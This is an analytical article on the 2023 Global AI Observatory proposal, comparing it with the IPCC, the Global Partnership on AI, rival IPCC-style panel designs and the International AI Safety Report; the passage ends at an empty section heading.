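# The Global AI Observatory: a 2023 proposal for a climate-panel equivalent for AI

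## The climate panel and early calls for an AI counterpart, 1988 to early 2023

The Global AI Observatory (GAIO) was a 2023 proposal for an international body that would collect facts about artificial intelligence and assess its risks and benefits for governments. Geoff Mulgan, Thomas Malone, Divya Siddarth, Saffron Huang, Joshua Tan and Lewis Hammond wrote the proposal and modelled the body on the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which has assessed climate research for governments since 1988. Nobody has set up a body under the GAIO name, but two international efforts now produce scientific assessments of AI: the International AI Safety Report, chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, and a 40-member scientific panel that the UN General Assembly established in August 2025.

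### How the IPCC works

The IPCC's members are governments, and scientists write its reports by assessing published research, without doing new research for them. In December 1988, the UN General Assembly passed a resolution asking for "internationally coordinated scientific assessments" of climate change, its likely effects and realistic responses to it, as Carbon Brief's *Q&A* on the panel's current difficulties (2026) recounts. In each cycle of work, the panel produces three main reports, on the physical science, on impacts and adaptation, and on cutting emissions, and then a synthesis report that combines them.

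The IPCC's *Preparing Reports* describes the panel's procedure. A report begins with a scoping meeting, where experts draft an outline. Member governments then decide whether to go ahead with the report and agree on its scope, schedule and budget. Governments, observer organizations and the bureau (the group of scientists who lead the work) nominate experts, and the bureau picks the authors from these nominees. It looks for a range of disciplines and regions, a balance of men and women, and a mix of newcomers and people who have worked on earlier reports.

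The authors give priority to peer-reviewed papers but may also use government and industry reports if they check the quality themselves. Outside experts volunteer to comment on the first draft. The authors revise it, write a short summary for policymakers, and send both texts to experts and governments at the same time. Every chapter has at least two review editors, who check that the authors have dealt with each comment, and the IPCC eventually publishes all the comments with the authors' replies. The authors use standard phrases to express how confident they are in key findings.

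Governments then meet to endorse the result. They "accept" the long chapters as a comprehensive and balanced assessment, without negotiating the wording. They "approve" the summary for policymakers by going through it line by line, with the authors in the room, until no country objects.

Kari De Pryck, a researcher at the University of Geneva, watched IPCC approval sessions between 2014 and 2022. A session usually lasts a week, De Pryck writes in *Governmental Approval*. Delegates ask for changes to a sentence or a figure, and the authors reply from a podium. If a few countries remain unhappy, the chair sends them into an informal huddle at the back of the room. If many do, the chair forms a contact group led by two government delegates, one from a developed country and one from a developing country. Delegates can agree among themselves to delete a statement, but they normally cannot change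 it against the authors' will without exposing the IPCC to severe criticism.

Because governments agree to every sentence of a summary, they find it hard to disown and are not supposed to dispute it later in climate negotiations. De Pryck counts this approval procedure among the main reasons for the IPCC's standing with policymakers. Governments can still distance themselves from a summary they have approved. In 2018 the United States approved the summary of a special report on 1.5°C of warming, but stated on record that its approval did not mean it endorsed all the findings. At that year's climate summit it joined Saudi Arabia, Kuwait and Russia in opposing a text that would have "welcomed" the same report.

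One drawback of government approval is that it can lead to bargaining over the text. During approval of the 2014 report on cutting emissions, several governments objected to a graph that grouped countries' emissions by income and to a paragraph on how well the Kyoto Protocol had worked. Both were relevant to the talks that led to the Paris Agreement. Some authors complained afterwards that the document had become a summary *by* policymakers. According to the philosopher John Broome, a paragraph on climate justice that he helped write survived in the synthesis report of the same cycle only after its authors threatened to resign. De Pryck also writes that authors who expect objections may soften a statement before any delegate asks. Still, in her account most government comments make the summaries clearer, and only some serve a national interest.

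The IPCC process is also slow. Tony Oweke, a former UN negotiator on AI for a bloc of developing countries, writes in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* (2026) that an IPCC cycle takes six to seven years, against about three for the equivalent body on biodiversity. Early cycles were shorter. By Carbon Brief's dates, the first ran from November 1988 to August 1990 and the third took four years, while the sixth took nearly seven and a half because of the pandemic and an unusually large number of reports. Drafting and two rounds of review take up most of a cycle, and the week of line-by-line approval accounts for very little of it.

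Government control of the schedule can also stall the work, as the present cycle has shown. It began in July 2023, and more than three years later governments have still not agreed when the three main reports should appear. In every earlier cycle they did so within two years. Many developed countries, small island states and the least developed countries want all three by 2028, in time for the next five-yearly review of progress under the Paris Agreement. *IPCC breaks budget deadlock, but impasse over its report timeline continues* (Basu, 2026) reports that Saudi Arabia, Russia, India, China and Kenya have resisted that deadline. They say that scientific rigor and wider participation require more time. De Pryck told Carbon Brief that there is clearly obstruction, but that some of the concerns about inclusion are legitimate. On December 4, 2026, governments agreed on a budget for 2027 and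 postponed the decision on dates until March, according to Carbon Brief's *IPCC 'agrees' 2027 budget, but defers AR7 timeline talks* (2026).

### Assessment and monitoring

The IPCC produces scientific assessments, which are reviews of existing research that appointed experts write for policymakers. Monitoring, by contrast, is the continuous collection of new facts. For AI, those facts would include incidents in which systems cause harm, which systems are in use and how many people they are used on, and how much companies and governments spend.

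The IPCC leaves monitoring almost entirely to others. Weather services, satellites and ocean buoys supply measurements, researchers publish papers about them, and the IPCC then assesses those papers. Even for greenhouse gas emissions, governments do the estimates themselves, using the panel's guidelines for national inventories.

Assessment and monitoring need different kinds of organization. Experts with other full-time jobs can write an assessment if there is a literature to assess, and they can publish it every year or every seven years. Monitoring needs permanent staff, common reporting formats, and a way to get facts from the people who hold them. If nobody has collected the facts, an assessment can do little more than point out the gap. A proposal for "an IPCC for AI" could therefore mean a panel that reviews research or a body that also gathers data, and the people who used the phrase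 did not always say which.

### The French and Canadian panel

The most serious early attempt came on June 7, 2018, when Canada and France called for an international study group that would become a global point of reference on AI research and practice. Under the plan in the Government of Canada's *Canada-France Statement on Artificial Intelligence* (2018), the group would include government experts and people from science, industry and civil society. They would work independently, with a small permanent staff. In a role close to the IPCC's, they would analyze the "scientific, technical and socioeconomic information" needed to understand AI and its consequences.

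By December the group had a name, the International Panel on Artificial Intelligence, and a mandate, which the office of the Prime Minister of Canada published. The panel would "produce reports and assessments, at the request of its members", on subjects from scientific advances to human rights and geopolitics. The mandate also uses the word "monitor", but only for keeping up with the work of the G7, the United Nations and the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose members are mostly wealthy countries. Nobody proposed collecting facts about AI systems themselves. Neither the statement nor the mandate mentions the IPCC, but the name made the parallel obvious, and press accounts, including Science|Business' *Global artificial intelligence research council launches* (2020), drew it openly.

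In May 2019 the two governments published a draft declaration of shared values and a structure with a steering committee, a secretariat, working groups on particular topics and an annual meeting of experts. The Government of Canada's *Canada and France work with international community to support responsible use* (2019) listed Germany, Italy, India, Japan, the United Kingdom, New Zealand and the European Union as having expressed interest. Of the other G7 countries, only the United States was not on the list. In *International AI ethics panel must be independent* (2019), published that August, the journal *Nature* urged governments to support the new group and shield it from undue influence.

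American officials worried that the panel would focus on regulation and so hold back innovation. They changed their minds in May 2020, largely out of concern about China's influence. Michael Kratsios, the White House's chief technology officer, said he and his colleagues had worked hard to make clear that "it would not be a standard-setting or policymaking body" (Global Government Forum, *US abandons boycott of global AI partnership*, 2020).

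By then the body had become the Global Partnership on AI (GPAI), losing the word "panel" from its name. *A new institution for governing AI?* (2024), a commentary from the Brookings think tank, attributes the change to American membership, because the Trump administration wanted no association with the IPCC or climate change. But G7 leaders had already used the new name in their *Biarritz Strategy for an Open, Free and Secure Digital Transformation* (2019), nine months before the United States joined. The decision to join therefore cannot explain the change, though American objections may, since the United States took part in the Biarritz summit as a G7 member.

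The change of function is better documented than the change of name. Fourteen countries and the European Union founded GPAI on June 15, 2020. In the *Joint statement from founding members of the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence* (2020), they set out to "bridge the gap between theory and practice" through research and applied projects, but did not promise regular assessments. Four working groups would cover responsible AI, data governance, the future of work, and innovation and commercialization, with an early look at how AI could help against COVID-19. The OECD would host the secretariat, and centers in Montréal and Paris would support the projects.

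### Why GPAI did not become an IPCC

Brookings attributes GPAI's difficulties to its structure, its funding and a mission that its participants never agreed on. The Montréal and Paris centers oversaw nearly all the substantive work, so the other members saw the two founders as in control and felt little ownership of the results. IPCC delegates, by contrast, commission each report, comment on it and argue over its summary. The process may be tiresome, but it gives them partial ownership of the finished report.

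GPAI's structure made it hard to fund. Governments can pay dues to an international organization fairly easily, but they find it nearly impossible to give money to a center that another government runs. The founders had also attracted members by suggesting that contributions would be small, voluntary or in kind. As a result, funding was uncertain, and staff kept leaving. Brookings puts the minimum for any new international body at $5 million to $7 million a year, guaranteed for five years. That is modest by the AI industry's standards, but GPAI's members had not planned for it. Canada had promised up to C$15 million over five years, and the other members' contributions were still unknown at the launch.

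The disagreement over GPAI's mission probably did the most damage. Many of the experts who joined believed they would recommend policy. The United States and some large European countries insisted from the start that governments should make policy, in places such as the OECD and the European Commission, and that GPAI should supply practical tools. The experts grew frustrated and produced little that governments could use. Meanwhile, the OECD's own expert network defined AI, devised a scheme for classifying AI systems and worked on tracking incidents. In July 2024 the OECD announced that GPAI, which had grown to 29 members, would merge with the OECD's AI policy work.

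Brookings clearly favors that merger, and its commentary argues in part against building any new institutions. Its account of GPAI's confused mission still fits the founding documents. The 2018 plan was for a group that would assess the state of knowledge, but by 2020 the members had agreed to a program of projects. GPAI is therefore weak evidence that an IPCC for AI cannot work, because its members never tried the IPCC's procedure. It is better evidence that governments may back the idea of such a panel and then decline to have it assess the state of knowledge.

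### The position in early 2023

The idea outlasted the French and Canadian plan. In 2023, Mulgan and Siddarth set out the GAIO proposal in the magazine *Noema* and noted that an IPCC for AI had been under discussion for several years. They wrote that no institution yet existed to advise the world on both the risks and the opportunities of AI.

The nearest equivalent was the OECD's AI Policy Observatory, an online platform launched in February 2020, the year after 42 countries adopted the organization's AI principles. It mapped national AI policies and trends, so officials could use it to compare what other governments were doing about AI, but it offered much less information about the systems themselves. Some governments tracked developments within their own borders, a few businesses pooled industry data, and Stanford University published a yearly collection of statistics, the AI Index. Mulgan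 and Siddarth thought that much still remained opaque, often deliberately.

Companies held most of the missing information. In 2023 industry produced 51 notable AI models and universities produced 15, according to *How the global community can come together to understand AI's risks*, a 2024 article on the OECD's AI website. The share of new AI PhDs who stayed in academia fell from 42% in 2011 to less than 20% by 2022. A review of the major developers found that they published almost nothing about the effects of their products.

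Governments were starting to regulate AI. The European Union was working on a law that would sort AI systems by level of risk and require language models to be identified as such. China had brought in strict rules on deepfakes, and its Cyberspace Administration was a potentially powerful regulator. The United Kingdom hoped its existing regulators could cope without new laws or institutions.

A straight copy of the IPCC would have served these governments poorly. An assessment that began when OpenAI released ChatGPT, in November 2022, and took as long as a typical IPCC cycle would be finished in 2029. IPCC authors also work mainly from public and academic research, and companies had kept much of the evidence on AI private. GAIO's designers therefore wanted a body that would work much faster than the climate panel and do its own monitoring, with an incident database and a registry of important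 AI systems alongside an annual report.

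## The 2023 proposal and who took it up

Most of GAIO's six authors worked on how people in large groups pool what they know. Mulgan, who once ran the British government's strategy team, is a professor of collective intelligence, public policy and social innovation at University College London. Malone directs the MIT Center for Collective Intelligence. Siddarth and Huang came from the Collective Intelligence Project, which Siddarth co-founded. Tan ran the Metagovernance Project, and Hammond worked at the Cooperative AI Foundation.

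Mulgan, Malone and colleagues published the proposal in three versions. The fullest, *The Case for a Global AI Observatory (GAIO), 2023*, appeared on July 6, 2023, on the website of the Carnegie Council for Ethics in International Affairs, a nonprofit. Only Mulgan and Siddarth signed the *Noema* essay, which was out by July 11, when the Brazilian site Outras Palavras ran it in Portuguese. In the essay, Mulgan thanks the other five for their work on "the first version", so some joint text came before it. That text may have been the shortest of the three, *The world needs a global AI observatory*, which MIT's Sloan School of Management published. It refers to the White House's October 2022 AI Bill of Rights as recent, which is only weak evidence that it came first.

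### Six activities

The MIT Sloan version lists four activities: an incident database, a registry of AI systems, work on AI's impacts, and an annual report. The two longer versions add a shared body of data on the AI industry and a service that offers governments policy options, including model laws.

The incident database would hold reports from all countries in one standard format. Each report would cover what a system was for, how people used it, how its developers had trained and evaluated it, and what happened. The main example is that somebody might use AI to help create a dangerous pathogen. Mulgan and Siddarth add the city of Rotterdam's misuse of an algorithm in welfare payments. In the Carnegie Council version, the authors also hope that standard reports would reduce misunderstandings between countries in an AI arms race, which they compare to the nuclear one, but they do not explain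 why governments would report on their military systems.

Mulgan and colleagues propose that the registry cover the AI applications with the largest social and economic effects, measured by the number of people affected, the person-hours of interaction and the stakes. These measures can rank systems differently. Suppose 500 million people use a chatbot for 10 minutes a day, which comes to about 83 million person-hours daily. Suppose also that a city uses another system to score 30,000 welfare recipients for possible fraud, and a caseworker spends half an hour a year on each score. That comes to about 41 person-hours a day, and the recipients may never use the system themselves. But a recipient who gets a bad score could lose the rent money, while most of the chatbot's users lose little from a bad answer.

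The chatbot affects about 17,000 times as many people as the welfare system and takes up about two million times as many person-hours. If officials multiplied people by stakes, the welfare system would rank higher only if they judged its stakes for each person to be more than 17,000 times as great. If they multiplied person-hours by stakes, that factor would have to be more than two million. The proposal gives no weights or rule for combining the measures, so its criteria cannot rank the two systems. It could have avoided ranking by setting a threshold for each measure and listing every system that passed any of them, though somebody would still have to choose the thresholds.

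The shared data would cover spending, geography, and the main fields and uses of AI. Many sources existed in 2023, but nobody had combined them in an accessible form, and much about investment remained hidden. Working groups on subjects such as labor markets, education, media and healthcare would gather evidence of AI's effects and forecast future ones, such as how language models would change jobs and skills. They would consider both benefits, such as the economic value of AI products, and harms, such as the effect of AI-driven social media on mental health and political polarization.

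The annual report would describe the state of AI and the choices facing governments. It would include a rolling set of predictions and scenarios, mainly about technologies likely to come into use within two to three years, and could build on Stanford's AI Index. Because the horizon is short, readers could soon check whether the predictions had come true, an advantage not mentioned in the proposal.

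The incident database, the registry and the industry data are all forms of monitoring. The working groups and the annual report are closer to the IPCC's kind of assessment, although the working groups would also collect their own data. Drafting model laws is neither monitoring nor assessment, and it creates a problem for the whole design.

### The case for collecting facts first

Mulgan and colleagues thought that governments did not understand AI well enough to regulate it sensibly, so shared knowledge was "a necessary condition for more serious regulation". Countries would not have to agree on the regulation itself. China had recently proposed to ban language models with content that subverted state power, and the United States would probably want as much freedom as possible, but both could use the same facts to set their own priorities. The authors also thought every country had a reason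 to take part, because none would benefit from out-of-control AI, just as none benefits from out-of-control pathogens.

Mulgan and Siddarth explained why the facts had to cover so many subjects. They listed eight kinds of harm, from bias to monopoly, eight domains, from war to education, and eight kinds of response, from bans to voluntary codes. These make 512 combinations, each of which might need its own treatment. They also worried about who would act if governments did not. They wrote that the large companies were publicly asking for regulation while working on proposals that would apply only to the main incumbents.

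The claim that shared knowledge is a *necessary* condition seems too strong, since the European Union was already well advanced with its AI law. Mulgan's favorite comparison, with the car, also counts against it. In an interview with Anja Kaspersen, a senior fellow at the Carnegie Council, published by the Council as *Quand la science rencontre le pouvoir, avec Geoff Mulgan* (2024), he described how societies learned to live with the car by adding speed limits, driving tests, drink-driving laws and emissions standards over many decades. Governments made those rules as they learned what cars did, without waiting for an agreed body of facts. GAIO needs only the weaker claim that governments without facts of their own regulate worse and depend more on what companies choose to tell them.

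GAIO would have differed from the IPCC most obviously in speed. The authors wanted quick assessments of new developments as well as an annual report. They do not say how GAIO would have made drafting and review faster than the IPCC's, or whether governments would approve its reports. Yet they wanted legitimacy comparable to the IPCC's, which depends partly on these procedures. To achieve it, they proposed a broad membership of governments, scientific bodies and universities, which would nominate the contributors. Mulgan and Siddarth expected much of the legitimacy to come from the quality of the work, which a new body can only show over time.

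The authors also planned to combine the knowledge and judgments of thousands of scientists and citizens through structured methods, known as collective intelligence. They called this essential for tracking new abilities in AI systems. This is sensible for products already in public use, because a large crowd will come across abilities and failures that a small panel would miss. It would work less well for unreleased models, which few people outside the company can try. The authors do not specify a method, so it is hard to judge how they would have turned thousands of contributions into a finding.

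The 2023 proposal included incentives for whistleblowers to reveal what companies kept to themselves, similar to those the US government offers employees who report harmful or illegal actions. The best-known American program, run by the Securities and Exchange Commission, pays informants a share of the penalties it collects. The Global AI Observatory (GAIO) would have had no penalties to share and no legal power to protect an employee from being fired or sued, so it would have needed both money and help from national governments to make the idea work.

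### What the design leaves open

None of the three versions names a funder, a budget or a host organization. In the interview with Kaspersen, Mulgan said that a new global body would need some money, but not very much. That may be right for a panel of part-time experts, but a body that ran a worldwide incident database and a registry would need permanent staff, and GPAI had already struggled to pay for much less.

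A more serious problem is that the proposal gave GAIO no power to compel disclosure. Companies held most of the facts it wanted, including the usage figures needed for the registry. Mulgan and colleagues hoped to persuade the major businesses that their attempts to control the agenda were "unlikely to survive for long" without a pooling of knowledge. A company that disagreed could have kept its data. Mulgan told Kaspersen that the incident registry would work "in the way the airlines do", by logging and sharing problems and near misses, a practice he credited with making flying much safer. But national laws require airlines to report accidents and serious incidents, and AI developers in 2023 had no comparable duty in most countries.

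The authors also don't say who would check the reports. A company could leave out its worst incidents, or a government could describe a surveillance system as traffic management. The two longer versions come closest to an answer when they suggest that GAIO would "ideally" set rules for access to models so that others could scrutinize them, but they don't say who would get access or what would happen if a developer refused. The Carnegie Council version cites the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites, but as an example of help with legislation, and the authors do not propose inspections.

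Model laws are also hard to reconcile with the promise, made in all three versions, of a "focus on facts and analysis more than prescription", with decisions left to governments. The IPCC follows a similar rule, usually described as being policy-relevant but non-prescriptive. It informs governments' choices without recommending one. But anyone who drafts a model law has to decide which systems it covers, who is liable when something goes wrong and how large the fines should be. GAIO could have reduced the conflict by publishing several competing drafts and setting out the likely effects of each. The MIT Sloan version avoids the conflict because it leaves out model laws.

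Mulgan later gave a good practical reason for including them. He told Kaspersen that only a handful of the world's 200 or so governments had any deep capacity to understand AI, and that the rest needed somebody to provide draft laws they could adapt. The need seems real, but another body could have met it. The United States, which had not wanted GPAI to make policy, would probably have objected to an observatory that drafted laws.

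In both longer versions, the authors complain that "wild claims of existential risk" had easily distracted the media and politicians. They do not argue the point, and it fits poorly with their own appeals to the risks of AI-assisted pathogens and out-of-control AI. Mulgan was more careful in *Not so Intelligent About Artificial Intelligence*, published in Global Brief that November, soon after Britain's AI safety summit. He accepted that longer-term risks were important, but wrote that people had too often talked them up as a deliberate strategy to keep governments from acting on harms AI was already causing, such as discrimination in criminal justice and mistakes in welfare.

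The authors said the greatest risk was "multiple unconnected efforts", none of which would gain enough traction. In the longer versions, they pointed to the many UN committees on digital technology that had achieved little. GAIO would itself have been another body, but they hoped to avoid adding to the fragmentation through formal links with UNESCO, the International Telecommunication Union (ITU, the UN's telecommunications agency), the International Science Council and the IEEE, an engineering association that sets technical standards. They also wanted to work closely with the OECD.

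### Who took it up

The earliest support came from people close to the proposal. In Carnegie Council's *A Framework for the International Governance of AI* (2023), the Council and the IEEE called for the immediate creation of a global AI observatory. The framework appeared on July 5, 2023, a day before the fullest version of the proposal. It drew on two expert workshops in June, and Mulgan had attended. Both texts call for an annual report focused on "technologies likely to go live in the succeeding two to three years". The framework is therefore better read as a companion to the proposal than as an independent endorsement.

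The framework changes the original design. GAIO would keep four separate registries, covering adverse incidents, new and expected applications, each system's history of testing and updates, and the origins of data, code and models. The testing histories were meant to help the many countries that cannot evaluate AI systems themselves. GAIO would also report as close to real time as possible, so that governments could respond before significant harm occurred. Because a new global body would take time to create, an existing neutral organization could run the observatory under the framework, which partly addresses the original's lack of a host.

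In the framework, GAIO is one of five components. Another is a body with "limited enforcement powers" to promote compliance with global standards, and GAIO's reports would help others judge whether AI systems met those standards. The link to enforcement adds some of the force that the six authors' version lacks. It could also make GAIO's work harder, because a company that might report an incident to a neutral archive has more reason to hold back if the report could be used against it.

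Kaspersen and the ethicist Wendell Wallach, who together directed the Carnegie Council's AI & Equality Initiative, then organized a submission to the UN's technology envoy in September 2023. The submission, Carnegie Council's *Envisioning Modalities for AI Governance* (2023), reprinted the Carnegie Council version of the proposal in full. It also included the abstract of Wallach, Reuel and Kaspersen's *Given the Absence of Hard Law, the Roles for Soft Law Functions*, a paper on what non-binding rules can do while governments have no binding ones. The three propose a Global AI Observatory "in line with Mulgan et al. (2023)" for work that existing institutions do not do well enough or that lies outside their mandates. The submission is not evidence that anyone at the UN used the proposal.

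Kaspersen's essay in the Carnegie Council submission addresses two of the gaps. She proposes an incident database that accepts anonymous reports, run by an organization with the technical ability to assess them. She also proposes a "declaration portal", borrowed from arms control, which would require companies and states to disclose what AI they are developing and using. She writes that one organization need not do all this and that several could share the functions. That is more realistic than waiting for a single new institution, but the efforts could again end up unconnected unless somebody coordinates them.

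A wider group of academics supported the idea in 2024. LaForge, Slaughter and colleagues published *Complexity and the Global Governance of AI*, whose 18 authors included the security expert Bruce Schneier and the political scientist Robert Axelrod. They drew on the study of complex systems, in which many interacting parts produce results that nobody planned. They argued that institutions governing AI need to expand quickly after surprises, track risks at several levels, have authority across borders, guard against concentrations of power, and build up scientific capacity as fast as AI advances. They called "some version" of a Global AI Observatory a promising proposal that could meet these requirements. They suggested that it might be a network of regional offices and could identify the events and measurements that would signal an unacceptable level of risk.

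GAIO meets only some of the requirements that LaForge and colleagues listed. Its six authors wanted speed and scientific capacity, but they gave the observatory no authority across borders. LaForge and colleagues also credited the idea to Wallach and Kaspersen, although the footnote links to the Carnegie Council page that names the six authors. The mistake is understandable, since Wallach and Kaspersen had done much to promote the idea.

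Adam Day, one of the 18, heads the Geneva office of the United Nations University's Centre for Policy Research. His book *The Forever Crisis* (2024) applies the same ideas to global governance in general, and the Carnegie Council later added a note above Mulgan and colleagues' text saying that the book refers to GAIO. Dahl's (2025) review, also titled *The Forever Crisis*, summarizes the book in detail and outlines its AI chapter. Day argues that rival powers would reject a global AI treaty and that AI would change too fast for one. He would rather see a critical mass of states gather around common norms. His model for governing AI includes reports that assess AI against agreed standards, global debate, studies of future risks, registries of incidents and good practices, and a certification toolbox.

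Most of that list matches the Carnegie Council and IEEE framework. The assessment against standards and the certification toolbox are in the framework but not in the six authors' proposal, so Day seems to have taken up the larger scheme, which includes the observatory. His support adds little to that of LaForge and colleagues, since he was one of them and the book and the paper describe the challenges of AI in nearly the same terms.

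Mulgan kept arguing for GAIO. In Global Brief he called it "a minimum step" and said governments would have to make the decisions, as they do on climate change. In the late-2023 interview with Kaspersen, he said the world might eventually need a body able to set standards and penalize countries or companies, but that shared knowledge had to come first. He thought the G20 might take up the idea in 2024, with Brazil in the lead, and hoped funding would follow.

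## Rival designs and the International AI Safety Report, 2023 to 2026

At least three other groups published plans for an IPCC-like body in 2023. In May, two months before GAIO, Joseph Bak-Coleman, James Mickens, Zeynep Tufekci and other academics called in *Nature* for an Intergovernmental Panel on Information Technology (summarized in Berkman Klein Center, *Create an IPCC-like body to harness benefits and combat harms of digital tech*, 2023). In July, *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) described a Commission on Frontier AI as one of four institutions the world might need. In October, two weeks before Britain's AI safety summit, Mustafa Suleyman and Eric Schmidt proposed an International Panel on AI Safety (IPAIS) in the *Financial Times* article *We need an AI equivalent of the IPCC* (2023). Eight days later, they and five others listed its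 design principles in *Proposal for an International Panel on Artificial Intelligence (AI) Safety (IPAIS)* (Suleyman, Cuéllar and colleagues, 2023).

Two of the seven IPAIS authors led AI companies at the time, Suleyman at the start-up Inflection AI and Dario Amodei at Anthropic, which he still runs. Another of the seven, Schmidt, had been chief executive of Google until 2011. None of the 11 people behind the Commission on Frontier AI, who included Bengio, led a company, but three worked at Google DeepMind, one at OpenAI, and another was an OpenAI contractor. GAIO also had a link to the industry, since Siddarth worked in the office of Microsoft's chief technology officer, according to the biographies in Mulgan and Siddarth's essay.

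| Design | Scope | Members | Distance from governments | New facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAIO | All AI, benefits and harms | Governments, scientific bodies and universities | Scientists do most of the work; governments decide policy | Incident database, registry, industry data |
| Panel on Information Technology | Digital technology, from search engines to language models | Experts in many fields, for UN member states | Intergovernmental, but makes no regulatory recommendations | Presses companies for data |
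| Commission on Frontier AI | Opportunities and risks of advanced AI | Many countries at the top, mostly scientists in working groups | A "clear buffer" between experts and policymakers | None, though it encourages research |
| IPAIS | Safety and security of advanced AI | Experts from companies, universities, governments and civil society | No diplomats or political appointees in charge | Data that companies volunteer; new benchmarks |

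Bak-Coleman and colleagues chose the widest scope because they were largely concerned with social media and other products already in daily use. According to Technology Times, they complained in their article that companies controlled the evidence about these products. Meta had sent a cease-and-desist notice to New York University researchers who were gathering data on its targeted advertising. For three years, Facebook's ranking algorithm counted an emoji reaction as five "likes", although the company's own data showed that posts drawing angry emojis were more likely to contain harmful or false material. Outsiders learned this from documents that reached the US Securities and Exchange Commission in 2021, which supports GAIO's plan to reward whistleblowers.

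The information technology panel could not have seized data either. But it would have represented UN member states, and Bak-Coleman and colleagues thought it could point out where companies disclosed too little and "motivate regulators" to demand more. That seems a better plan than GAIO's, which relied mainly on persuading the companies themselves. It would still have been slow and would have needed regulators willing to take on very large firms.

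Ho and colleagues acknowledged that researchers had published far less on the risks of advanced AI than the 14,000 scientific papers behind a recent IPCC assessment. They suggested that the commission could hold conferences, publish research agendas and write a common framework of concepts, as the UN-backed biodiversity panel had done. They expected broad representation to make the commission more legitimate, but it could make a meaningful consensus less likely, because experts on advanced AI had no discipline as robust as climate science to protect them from political pressure. They concluded that fast-moving technology might call for advisory panels with less formal structure and less political authority.

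IPAIS was the narrowest of the four designs, and its sponsors expected it to be cheap. Like the IPCC, it would do no primary research and propose no policies. Yet Suleyman and Schmidt wanted it to find out which models existed, what they could do, and who was deploying them and where, which is information a registry like GAIO's would collect. The panel too would have depended on what companies chose to share, so to encourage disclosure it would protect their intellectual property and seek no regulatory authority.

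The company leaders involved in IPAIS had data that no academic could get, and they might have persuaded their competitors to share theirs. But the plan would have required little of their own firms, and Suleyman and Schmidt opened their case by warning against "over-regulating" before lawmakers understood the technology. Three months earlier, Mulgan and Siddarth had complained that large corporations wanted to take control of the agenda. That complaint applies only partly to IPAIS, because the proposal also called for company transparency and stable funding to keep the panel independent.

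### The case for several bodies

All four plans gave the job of informing governments about AI to one organization. Pouget, Dennis and colleagues (2024) argued in *The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI's Risks* that no single organization could do it. The paper had 24 authors and grew out of a workshop that the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace and the Oxford Martin School held in July 2024. Its objection is harder for GAIO to overcome than the lack of a budget or host, because funding would not resolve it.

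As with the IPCC, governments more readily accept a report they helped to write, but their involvement slows it down. Many poorer countries, along with China and France, worry about missing out on AI's benefits, so a report on dangers alone could lose their support. But a report that covered everything would take longer and be less coherent, and Britain and the United States might feel that it diluted the discussion of risk.

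Pouget and colleagues also argued that a body relying on peer-reviewed work would miss what only companies know about their newest systems, as well as important research that scientists publish before review. If it accepted company data instead, it would have to find its own way to check them, and companies have commercial and legal reasons to share data selectively.

Pouget and colleagues therefore recommended two reports. The UN would produce one over several years, covering a wide range of benefits and risks, with governments closely involved as they are in the IPCC. Independent scientists would write the other at least once a year, covering only the risks of advanced AI, and governments would do little more than endorse the list of questions. Pouget and colleagues advised the UN against copying its committee on atomic radiation, whose scientists take comments from governments but do not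 need their approval. They thought this arrangement worked for radiation because the science is fairly stable and the committee avoids economic questions.

The annual report would need a permanent host, but Pouget and colleagues found no ideal one. The new network of government AI safety institutes had technical knowledge but few members, most of them wealthy. The OECD had long experience of yearly expert reports, but China was unlikely to join it as an equal partner. The International Science Council was less politically contentious, but it often raised money project by project. If the world could manage only one report, they would have chosen the UN to host it.

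Pouget and colleagues' plan for two efforts is closer to the GAIO proposal than it first seems. The GAIO proposal described "multiple unconnected efforts" as the greatest risk, but Pouget and colleagues wanted their two efforts connected. The UN could formally request the annual report as material for its own, and the two bodies could share advisers or staff and attend each other's meetings. They warned only against ties so close that a delay or quarrel in one would hold up the other. The GAIO proposal had also included formal links with several existing organizations.

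The two groups disagree about whether one body could publish a fast, wide-ranging report every year and still have legitimacy like the IPCC's. Pouget and colleagues have the better argument, because the GAIO proposal never explained how the observatory would achieve both.

Their objection is much weaker against GAIO's monitoring. Countries would have to agree on what counts as an incident, but they could log incidents in the same format without agreeing on what the incidents mean or negotiating every entry. The database would also become more useful as more countries joined. Neither of the two reports would provide this monitoring. The nearest substitute in the paper is a trusted intermediary that would collect test results, usage figures and observed effects from companies, remove the sensitive details and pass the rest to researchers. Pouget and colleagues left open who would run it, though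 they thought the safety institutes were well placed to help.

### From Bletchley Park to the second report

A version of the annual report that Pouget and colleagues proposed already existed when they wrote. At the Bletchley Park summit in November 2023, the British government commissioned a "state of the science" report on advanced AI, with the support of 28 countries and the European Union. Bengio led the work, and his team presented an interim version at the next summit, in Seoul in May 2024.

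Pouget and colleagues thought the interim report an impressive start for the time and money available, but they also listed its limits. It covered risks but not benefits, and it left out narrower systems, such as facial recognition and recommendation algorithms, that were already having large effects. Most of the countries involved were rich, and Britain had set the procedures alone. The report's writers could use only published sources. Ireland's representative on the advisory panel dissented in public, finding the general tone "excessively negative".

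The first full edition, now called the International AI Safety Report, came out in January 2025, shortly before the Paris summit. It drew on 100 experts from 33 countries and intergovernmental organizations (Ali, 2025, *Princeton SPIA Experts Contribute to Global Report on AI Safety*). Its subjects ranged from biological attacks and the manipulation of public opinion to copyright and the environment.

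Within months, the writers had decided that one report a year was too slow. Bengio, Clare and Prunkl wrote in *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track* that the field was moving too fast for an annual report to capture. The first "key update", on AI's capabilities and what they meant for risk, came out on October 15, 2025. A second, on technical safeguards and risk management, followed on November 25, according to the Australian Department of Industry's *Second key update* (2025). The number of AI companies with risk management frameworks had more than doubled that year, but nobody could yet be sure how well the frameworks worked, according to AAP's *Second Key Update of the International AI Safety Report released*.

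The second full edition appeared on February 3, 2026, two weeks before a summit in Delhi. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) narrowed its subject to "emerging risks", those arising at the frontier of AI capabilities. They dropped topics such as bias, privacy and copyright, partly to avoid overlap with the new UN scientific panel. This is close to the division of labor Pouget and colleagues had recommended. In his foreword, Bengio attributes the change to "extensive consultation" and does not mention their paper, although Kwan Yee Ng and Scott Singer, who co-wrote it, were in the 2026 writing group.

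The Safety Report also resembles the looser advisory panel that Ho and colleagues, including Bengio, had thought might suit AI better than a formal commission. Its links to the other 2023 plans are weaker. About 70 people reviewed the 2026 edition informally, including Hammond from GAIO and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar from the IPAIS group. Their involvement shows that these people knew each other's work, but not that either plan influenced the report.

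### How the report is made

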